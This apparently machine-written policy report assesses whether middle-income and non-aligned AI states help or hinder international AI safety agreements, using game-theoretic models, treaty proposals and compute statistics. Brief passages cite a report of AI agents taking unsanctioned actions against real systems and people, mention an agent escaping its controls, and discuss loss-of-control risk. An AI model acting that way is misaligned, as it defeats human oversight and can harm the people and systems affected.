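# Middle-income countries as AI powers and their effect on international AI safety agreements

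## The countries, the terms and the kinds of agreement at issue

International coordination on AI safety is joint action by states to reduce serious risks from AI, such as AI helping people build biological weapons or humans losing control of AI systems. It ranges from sharing incident reports to treaties that would cap the size of the models anyone may train. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so proposals for such agreements usually begin with those two governments. But India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Gulf monarchies also buy chips, train models, write AI laws and vote in the bodies where governments negotiate, while keeping ties to both the United States and China. Analysts disagree about whether the growing capability of these states makes safety agreements easier or harder to reach and keep.

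### Income, influence and alignment

The World Bank classifies countries by gross national income per person, converted to dollars by a method that smooths short-term swings in exchange rates. For the year to June 2027, Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the lower-middle band as $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper-middle band as $4,636 to $14,375, based on 2025 income. The World Bank's country lists from the previous year put India and Nigeria in the lower-middle band and Brazil, Indonesia and China in the upper-middle band. China's place there suggests that income per person is a poor guide to a country's weight in AI. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) records only six reclassifications in July 2026, none of which affect these countries.

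Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are high-income countries, but this report includes them because they too deal with both superpowers. An account of non-aligned AI powers that left them out would miss some of the most important bargains over chips.

"Middle power" usually means a state with real influence abroad but without the means of a superpower, though scholars of international relations have never agreed on its boundaries. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, list the criteria people use: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a government describes itself. As a result, people who write about middle powers and AI often have different countries in mind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) deals chiefly with Europe, Japan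 and South Korea. de Hoop Scheffer, Jagtiani and colleagues (2024), in *Pivotal Powers 2024*, study Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye. The two groups barely overlap, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. For example, American chip supply depends on European lithography machines and Korean memory, but we can't infer anything about Nigeria's bargaining position from that.

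Schwab and colleagues use a narrower term, "AI middle power", for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but matters as a market, a regional influence or a regulator. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate how frontier models are created, but it can affect how companies deploy them. Earlier writers had reserved the label for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth criterion because it would exclude Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, all of which are drafting significant rules. Their sample includes India, Brazil, Nigeria and the Emirates, but not Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. It also includes France and Canada, whose developers Mistral and Cohere fall below the study's threshold for frontier models. A country would leave the category if its developers crossed that threshold.

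A non-aligned state works with both the United States and China and has no obligation to follow either. Japan is a middle power but is not non-aligned, because it is an American ally. An earlier round of the project by de Hoop Scheffer and colleagues, covering every country on their list except Nigeria, found governments happy to work with the West on many issues but unwilling to accept "us-versus-them" choices. They preferred to hedge and to deal with each issue separately. India and South Africa, for instance, abstained from the UN General Assembly's March 2022 resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kazakhstan has also hedged in AI diplomacy, joining both Pax Silica, a US-led group on chips and supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed.

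### Three ways of being an AI power

A state can be an AI power because it owns chips, trains models, or has a market or a vote that others need, and it can have one of these without the others.

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. A state that owns these chips can train models or rent out the capacity, but ownership does not guarantee control. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics and industry, which plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia and so remains exposed to US jurisdiction. The goal of such projects is usually called "sovereign AI", meaning chips, data or models that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Almost no country can achieve full independence, from minerals through to applications.

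A country can train respectable models without approaching the frontier. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, and Brookings judges that the Korean models do not match the best American or Chinese ones. Such a model may serve local languages and industries well. It also gives its owner a fallback if foreign suppliers cut off access, but little influence over what the leading laboratories do.

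A government needs no chips to have market power, since it can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens. Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over how much those conditions affect AI in other countries. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so strict rules in one market change little elsewhere. Others argue that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. If the paperwork view is right, India's or Brazil's market gives its government influence over how companies deploy AI there, but much less over how they build it.

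Votes are similarly limited, because they can confer or withhold legitimacy but cannot by themselves stop a training run. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy adviser who said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to make such a call count. The adviser concluded that middle powers need a coalition.

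### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term similarly, as systems that match or exceed today's most advanced AI.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. The research group Epoch AI treats it as a useful proxy for capability, and it helps regulators because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

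An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a country that has one keeps it even if relations with the developer's home government worsen.

Regulators use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which some duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. The much stricter draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability alone, and *A Frugal AI Framework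 for India* (2026) lists the rival definitions and concludes that none is generally agreed.

The level at which the training limit is set largely decides how many countries an agreement has to include. A limit of 10^26 operations mainly concerns the few states that host the largest developers, but a limit of 10^24 would already have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model trained with roughly 4 × 10^24. The same draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so universities and mid-sized firms in every country discussed here could afford enough chips to fall under the rule. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless regulators raise it, and Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models of a given size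 more capable. The number of states that matter to an agreement can therefore grow without any of them changing policy.

### Four levels of coordination

The least demanding form of safety coordination is sharing information and incident reports. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Under a reporting scheme, governments would share accounts of such events. Any group of willing states can start one. Each new member adds what it has seen on its own territory, and the others can still share reports if a state stays out, though they will lack that state's information. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican proposal for minimum compatibility by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk classes and incident reports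 that other governments can read. The users of AI cannot supply the developers' own knowledge, and private firms hold much of the data on what models can do. The United States and China, or at least their companies, therefore still have to cooperate if the reports are to cover events before release.

Joint testing and common standards require competent testers and access to the models. For closed models, the developer has to grant that access, so testers again need the cooperation of American and Chinese firms. Open-weight models are easier to test because any capable institute can download and examine them. Chatham House considers smaller coalitions well suited to this work because common evaluation methods would spare developers in poorer countries from paying to certify the same product several times. Countries with many languages can also contribute, since safety tests in English may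 miss failures in Hindi or Hausa.

Which states must join an agreed prohibition depends on what it bans. Schwab and colleagues distinguish bans on a capability (what a system can do, whatever its use), on a use, and on a harmful outcome. A ban on a use needs wide membership because it has to hold wherever people might use the system that way, and a middle-income country can enforce it on its own territory. A ban on a capability applies to whoever builds the model, so it requires the United States and China first, and then any other state whose developers come close to the forbidden capability.

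The most demanding level of agreement combines binding limits on training with verification that states comply. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would form the initial executive council, and member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. The plan needs both countries, but they could not sustain a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, the next closest actor would undermine the halt, probably within a couple of years. They therefore concluded that a halt must cover all countries, but acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

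### Two rival claims

One claim is that more capable non-aligned states broaden, broker and legitimise agreements. The case for broadening them starts from the low participation in existing efforts. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. Perhaps the strongest argument for including the rest is that a regime against risks that cross borders has to be global to work. Chesterman also notes that human rights norms grew out of commitments that many states joined before the obligations became demanding.

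Evidence for brokerage is more indirect. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that initiatives led by middle powers such as Canada, the UK and South Korea have tended to stay open to China and other non-Western states. These are American allies, though, so the finding doesn't show that India or Brazil could do the same or better. They plausibly could, because a government on good terms with both superpowers can carry proposals that neither would accept from the other. Participants in a discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* argued that middle powers and "global-majority" states should be involved because national approaches to AI risk are fragmented and mostly non-binding.

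The opposing claim is that the same states add hold-outs, places to relocate and rival forums. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between NATO members and China that caps training compute, with some states outside it that have much less capability, but not a negligible amount. In Finke's representative case of what would drive a signatory to withdraw, a non-signatory that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. Because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, so that signatories could stay ahead. On these assumptions, one outsider's purchase could cause the whole agreement to collapse. Finke presents the scenario as deliberately pessimistic and expects signatories to press outsiders to join.

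Companies add to the problem if they move to permissive jurisdictions, as Chesterman thinks they tend to do. A state that welcomes them could gain investment while others bear the burden of restraint. New groupings may also compete with one another. Chatham House favours small coalitions but warns that, if handled poorly, they could leave AI governance more fragmented than before.

The two claims can both be true, because acquiring chips makes a state's signature more valuable and its absence more damaging. Which effect is larger probably depends on the level of coordination. One state's absence does limited damage to a scheme for sharing incident reports, but it could defeat a limit on training if that state has enough chips. These states may also matter little either way, a possibility to which neither side gives much weight. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China coalition with serious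 fears about AI could bring in nearly everyone else through benefits and sanctions, or suppress development elsewhere. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that countries without frontier developers can constrain frontier development through their own laws.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these disagreements. Formal models show what self-interested states would do under stated assumptions, which may be wrong. Measures of chips and AI models indicate what a country could do. National strategies, laws and opinion surveys show what governments and publics say they want. Governments' deals over chips and access to models show what they accepted when something valuable was at stake. Signatures on declarations and votes on military AI are easy to count, but many of them require little of a government. The nuclear, climate and ozone negotiations offer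 the longest record of how non-aligned and poorer states behave once obligations become binding, but controlling software is very different from controlling uranium or refrigerants.

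## What formal models predict when more states become capable

Game theory can predict how self-interested states would act as more of them acquire their own chips and AI models. The predictions depend heavily on the kind of problem a safety agreement has to solve. Another capable state has a different effect on a race, on a treaty with free riders, and on a ban that a single breach would ruin.

### A race with more competitors

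*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

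If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(e × n), capped at 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%, and with ten teams it reaches 90%. The risk rises because recklessness leaves a team worse off only if it would have won anyway, and each extra competitor makes that less likely.

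The result depends on what the teams know. If all capabilities are public, the leader need only worry about the runner-up, and sets its safety at its lead divided by e (again up to 1). More teams make a narrow lead more likely, so the danger rises here too. But if each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and in a large field a weak team is unlikely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 10% to 22% when capabilities are public, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% when they are private.

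Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this with a model in which information about rivals can raise the danger but can also lower it, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

The 2013 model draws every team's capability from the same range, which poorly describes Brazil or Nigeria entering a race with the United States. In the public-information version, a newcomer that ranks third or lower does not change the leader's behaviour. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a laggard with low capability avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The worrying case is probably a state that is behind but thinks it could catch up. In the laboratory game in *Falling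 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind found unsafe development attractive because it offered a chance to recover, even when they bore substantial risk themselves.

A state that acquires chips increases the number of competing teams, n, if it funds a rival laboratory, but not if it rents its data centres to an existing American one. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors.

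### Treaties and free riders

Teams in a racing model cannot sign agreements. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how large a treaty can grow when no authority can force states to join or stay.

In a model of ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would do this alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten did it, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, leaving it 6.5 ahead.

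Three states that restrained themselves together would each lose 0.5, so they would have no reason to sign a treaty. Four would each gain 0.5, while the six outsiders would each gain 4 without restraining themselves. Members would stay, because if one left, the other three would abandon restraint and the leaver would get nothing. An outsider that joined as a fifth member would get 1.5 instead of 4, so it would stay out. The stable size is the smallest whole number above the ratio of what a state loses by restraining itself to what its restraint gives each state. Here that ratio is 3.5, so the stable size is four.

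Under that rule, the number of treaty members does not depend on how many states there are in the world. With twenty states instead of ten, the treaty still has four members, and the number of free riders rises from six to sixteen. The members' restraint then produces only 20% of the possible total gain, down from 40%.

Barrett's model can produce very large treaties, but only when they achieve little. If a state's restraint lowers its own payoff by 149 units and gives every state, including itself, 1 unit, then 150 states can sustain full cooperation, but each ends up only 1 unit better off. Hold-outs also do well in the model. When states decide one after another, the early ones refuse and the last few have to restrain themselves. A government that announces early and credibly that it won't sign may therefore be acting shrewdly.

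These results depend on the strong assumptions that states are identical and that each can see what all the others do. The second is harder to meet for AI training and would require verification. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) instead lets some states be more vulnerable to the shared harm than others. In that model, at most two vulnerable states stay together when states can leave without penalty, so an agreement's withdrawal terms may matter as much as its entry terms.

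### Payments and penalties

Members can enlarge a treaty by paying other states to join. In the ten-state example, a fifth member would be 2.5 worse off than if it had stayed outside, but its restraint would benefit the four existing members by a total of 4. They could pay it slightly more than 2.5 and still gain. This assumes that the original four stay. If one of them left while the other three and the new member kept to the treaty, the state that left would receive 4 and pay nothing.

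*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader, instead of paying it, shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the capability gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. An offer that works with one non-aligned state may therefore fail with another that is closer to the frontier or further from it.

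Conditional promises ("we will restrain ourselves if you do") are another option, but *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that they help only when they are binding. If states can go back on them, the promises don't change their incentives, and the original dilemma remains.

Trade penalties can change the result more than payments do. Suppose each member imposes a trade loss of 0.5 on each outsider without losing anything itself. Before counting these penalties, joining still leaves a state 2.5 worse off, but it now avoids a loss of 0.5 for every existing member. With four members, a state that joins avoids a loss of only 2, so outsiders stay out, but with six it avoids a loss of 3, so every remaining state does better by joining. Six members are enough to bring in the rest whether the world has ten states or twenty.

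If each outsider retaliates by imposing the same loss on each member, a state that joins avoids the members' penalties but incurs the outsiders'. The tipping point then rises to eight members in a world of ten states and thirteen in a world of twenty. Having more independent states does make the problem harder if they are willing to retaliate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) analysed this kind of linkage in general in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. An influential climate proposal by the economist William Nordhaus assumes that outsiders would promise in advance not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg considered such a promise not credible. If outsiders can retaliate, linkage either leaves the dilemma unchanged or creates two stable outcomes, one in which all states join and one in which none do.

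In experiments where people played the game, groups tried linkage more often but coordinated less well when a single player could impose it on everyone. When linkage took effect only with enough votes to reach the tipping point, groups tried it less often but succeeded more, and did better overall. The ozone treaty had a similar design. It restricted trade with non-members and took effect only once a minimum number of countries had joined.

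### Agreements that one breach would ruin

In Barrett's model, a state that stays out of an agreement reduces its benefit a little. But some AI agreements would fail completely if a single capable state broke them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, reasons this way about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at almost every cognitive task. It argues that one reckless project outside a treaty could undo the caution of every state inside it.

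If each capable state complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all of them comply is 0.90 with two states and only 0.60 with ten. To reach 0.90 with ten states, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99. The count includes every state able to do what the agreement forbids, whether or not it has signed.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because governments watch one another and respond to the same events. If all states always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 0.95 regardless of their number. In an intermediate case, a shared shock (say, a cheap new training method) leads every state to break the rules with probability 0.03, and each state's remaining risk is independent. Each state's overall reliability is still 0.95, but the chance that all ten comply rises from 0.60 under independence to about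 0.79. However, correlation also makes a failure more likely to involve many states at once.

Enforcement can also offset the risk of having more states with the capability. If other states detect and stop four out of five breaches before they do any harm, each state's chance of causing a failure falls from 5% to 1%, and an agreement among ten states has a 90% chance of surviving. So the number of capable states matters most when inspectors have little access and nobody is willing to intervene.

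### Matching the models to the agreements

None of these models gives much reason to fear that additional states would undermine the sharing of incident reports. Members can keep the reports among themselves, which weakens the incentive to free-ride, and a member that fails to report withholds only its own information. The racing model does give some reason to be careful about what the reports contain. Explaining how an agent escaped its controls is useful to everyone, but revealing how close a laboratory is to its rival might intensify competition.

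Shared testing standards look more like the tipping games. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, the agreement against oil pollution from ships. Coastal states could keep non-complying tankers out of their ports, so each country that adopted the standard gave the others more reason to adopt it. India or Brazil could help tip an AI standard into wide adoption in the same way because of the size of its market, even if it had no frontier models of its own.

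Barrett's treaty model suits rules against harms that add up across countries, such as AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks from each state's territory. It typically predicts that a small group of states will take on the burden while others benefit. A cap on training to prevent superintelligence is closer to the weakest-link case, where one additional capable state outside the agreement could be enough to defeat the cap. The race model describes what happens before any agreement exists or after one collapses.

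### Would self-interest be enough?

Treaties and penalties are less necessary if states would stop racing on their own. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argued that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or race. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A safe victory is worth 1, while loss of control harms both states by an amount C, which can be greater than 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, disaster could not be worse than a hated rival's victory.

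A state whose rival is pausing prefers to pause too when C is at least

(W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. B, the speed gained by racing, equals 0.15 divided by the level of technological uncertainty.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with uncertainty at 0.1, a joint pause becomes stable once the cost reaches about 1.6. At about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival were racing. Between these costs, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already described the superpowers as facing this kind of trust problem.

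The formulas imply that laggards are less willing to pause. If the frontrunner has a capability lead of 0.2, it will pause alongside its rival however small C is, but the laggard will pause only if C is at least 3.6. For a laggard with almost no chance of winning, the threshold rises to about 4.2. This is partly an artefact, since the payoffs include no cost for racing itself. A real government with a negligible chance of success would have to pay for the chips, and would probably spend the money on something else. Still, the calculation shows why a state some way behind Washington and Beijing might keep racing even when the cost of catastrophe is high enough for those two to stop.

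Roussel and colleagues model only two states, arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. They expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational, but they infer this from Armstrong and colleagues rather than deriving it themselves. To show that governments increasingly fear loss of control, they cite expert statements, opinion polls (mostly American), and official steps such as summits and new safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has grown since 2023, but it does not show that any government puts C above the threshold. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly conditional result, finding that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

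### A treaty led by the two superpowers

Scher and colleagues' plan does not require every state to come to fear superintelligence. The two superpowers' executive council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want few states to hold a veto so that the council can act quickly. Most middle-income countries would therefore join an arrangement whose rules other states could change without their consent.

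MIRI says countries that join the coalition could use its computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the expense of monitoring, so the founders would pay most of it in the early years.

Non-member states would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of AI services developed in those states. Any state that made credible progress towards superintelligence, whether a member or not, would face sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the draft acknowledges a right to narrow military operations if other methods fail. A member that withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face the same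 measures afterwards.

These terms address most of the difficulties in the models. Withholding chips reduces the number of capable states, trade bans penalize states that stay outside, and the withdrawal rules penalize those that leave. Hardware seizures would stop some breaches before they succeed. MIRI's case that outsiders could not build their own supply is fairly strong for now, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. MIRI also notes that outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

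The political assumptions are weaker, because the plan requires two rivals to agree and then to punish their own partners. MIRI expects other countries to join because most of those with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. MIRI may be right, since a non-aligned state could no longer play the superpowers off against each other if they acted together. But each superpower would be tempted to make an exception for a country that hosts its data centres or supplies its oil. Such an exception would do little damage if the country had few chips, but would recreate the weakest-link problem if it had many.

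### Middle powers without the superpowers

Another proposal starts from the opposite assumption, that neither superpower will move first. Its designers argue that middle powers can't individually win or stop a race to superintelligence, which leaves them with a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its sovereignty. The wager also depends on the superpower keeping control of what it builds, which the ally has little say over.

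The designers therefore want middle powers to form a binding coalition and press everyone else to accept verification like that in Scher and colleagues' draft. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services from outside the coalition. If a state crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

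The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Barrett and Dannenberg's reasoning supports this delay, since no country makes a large sacrifice while the coalition is still weak. But the 20% threshold is a tipping point only if exclusion would hurt a superpower more than abandoning superintelligence would, and a government that expects superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses to get it. The agreement's designers concede that even complete isolation may not be enough to deter a superpower by then.

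One critic objected that the United States could pressure members separately and make early defection attractive. In the ten-state example with trade penalties and no retaliation, each state is better off by 2 than if it left when all ten are members, so an outside power has to offer slightly more than 2 to get the first to leave. The offer needed then falls by 0.5 with each departure. Once only six members remain, staying has no advantage, and the coalition can break up without further bribes.

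The reply to the critic was that the treaty could impose very heavy penalties on defectors, and that members would need a deep conviction about the dangers of superintelligence. Penalties would make defection less attractive, but conviction is the more demanding requirement. A government that joined mainly for better trade terms could accept a better offer, while one that regards an American or Chinese victory as the end of its independence would be hard to win over. The proposal assumes that enough governments hold this second view, including some that now rely on the United States or China for their chips.

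### When restraint may stop being possible

All these plans assume that governments could still restrain AI development once they decided to. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may lose this ability, and several of the ways this could happen involve states outside the two superpowers.

The argument begins with a treaty much like that of Scher and colleagues, in which inspectors must find chips before they can monitor them. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might deal with a few states that acquire substantial hardware and refuse tracking, but enough untracked hardware in such states could make the whole system unworkable. The amount of untracked hardware matters more than its share of the world total, because even if American data centres hold most of the world's chips, the untracked remainder may be large enough for one dangerous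 training run. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

Better algorithms also make an existing stock of chips more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that requires 10^26 operations now would require 10^24 in about four years at the slower rate, or in little more than one year at the faster rate. A finished model is even harder to contain, because it may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run.

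Barnett treats a country's refusal to allow inspections as a separate, reversible problem. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust, and satellite images or electricity records could replace some visits. Recovering chips that have spread widely is much harder. The two problems reinforce each other, since a large stock of chips is manageable if the country holding it admits inspectors but may not be otherwise.

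A plan built around the United States and China relies on each being able to bring its allies with it. Barnett warns that this approach fails if more states become capable and fewer clearly align with either side, because negotiators then have more governments to satisfy.

The paper assumes that dangerous models will continue to require large amounts of computing power, at least for a while, and it does not show that India, Indonesia or the Gulf monarchies would refuse inspection. It also gives no figure for how much hardware would be too much, and Barnett says that nobody knows. That uncertainty could make cooperation harder. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that states have good reason to cooperate when they know where a catastrophic threshold lies, but that free-riding returns when they don't.

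Barnett recommends acting before the threshold is clear. Governments would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and instead offer them remote access to large, trackable data centres. They would allow chipmaking equipment to go only to places likely to accept verification later. Under this policy, middle-income countries would keep access to computing power but give up the control over it that sovereign AI programmes are meant to secure. If they looked for suppliers outside the system, the policy could produce some of the untracked hardware it was supposed to prevent.

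## How much AI capability these countries have

Barnett's warning about untracked hardware applies only if states outside the two superpowers hold enough chips to train a dangerous model. These states hold a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026 (reported in 何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 10%, and all other countries, including Japan, South Korea and all of Europe, share the remaining 18% or so.

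The table below compares six non-aligned states with the superpowers. The figures for planned data centres come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The investment figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, except Saudi Arabia's, which comes from Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. The shares of employees who use AI at work come from The National (2026), and the model scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Dashes mark missing figures.

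| Country | Share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 | Very large data centres announced, not yet capacity in use | Private AI investment, 2025 | Employees using AI at work | Domestic model and independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | – | $285.9 billion | – | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| China | about 10% | – | – | over 80% | – |
| All others, including the six below | about 18% | – | – | – | – |
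| India | – | 5 GW | – | over 80% | Sarvam 105B: 18 (older version of the test) |
| Brazil | – | 2.5 GW | – | – | – |
| Indonesia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nigeria | – | – | – | over 80% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 3.5 GW | $2.03 billion | over 80% | – |
| UAE | – | 5 GW | – | over 80% | Falcon and K2 families: – |

### What the figures count

Epoch AI estimates each country's share of the world's AI computing power mainly from customs records, which is possible because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It weights chips by performance. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

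Customs records don't always show where a chip goes after its first shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* notes that this gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips. If so, an inspector who relied on Malaysia's import data alone would look for those chips in Malaysia when they were in China.

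A chip's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A Microsoft data centre in India adds to the chips on Indian soil, but an American company decides who uses them. Even the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, mostly belong to companies rather than states, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "Other" customers, who probably include many buyers in the six countries.

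Counts of individual sites are more concrete but cover less. In July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 of the largest AI data centers, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, and 18% of that would be about 8 million. This estimate combines two data sets with different methods, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

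Some rankings mix existing chips with planned ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million. But the Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that the Stanford index put the world total at roughly 17.1 million, so the Emirati figure must include chips that had not been installed. The announced gigawatts in the table are also uncertain, because Europe 2031 warns that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe may face a higher risk of failure or delay. It still expects countries other than the United States, China and those in Europe to hold around 11% of the world's computing power by the end of the decade.

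Saudi Arabia ranked tenth in the world in private AI investment in 2025, but the US total was about 140 times as large. These figures exclude government money. Including it would hardly change the US total, since US public spending on AI contracts and grants came to only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. It could raise the Gulf's total considerably, because state funds finance much of the construction there. Investment figures for India can overstate the country's own resources, because they include large sums that foreign companies have pledged but not yet spent. According to ThePrint, Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion, and Amazon has pledged more than $35 billion by 2030.

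Research talent is harder to compare. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI, but a per-person measure favours small rich countries and would make India look weak even if it had many engineers. The United States still has the largest total, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, which may eventually help countries such as India that have lost people to it.

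### What an Indian model shows

Sarvam 105B is the best-documented attempt by any of the six countries to build a large model. The Indian company Sarvam trained it from scratch in India, using computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, and released the weights. It scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Open-weight models of similar size scored higher: 23 for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air, 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

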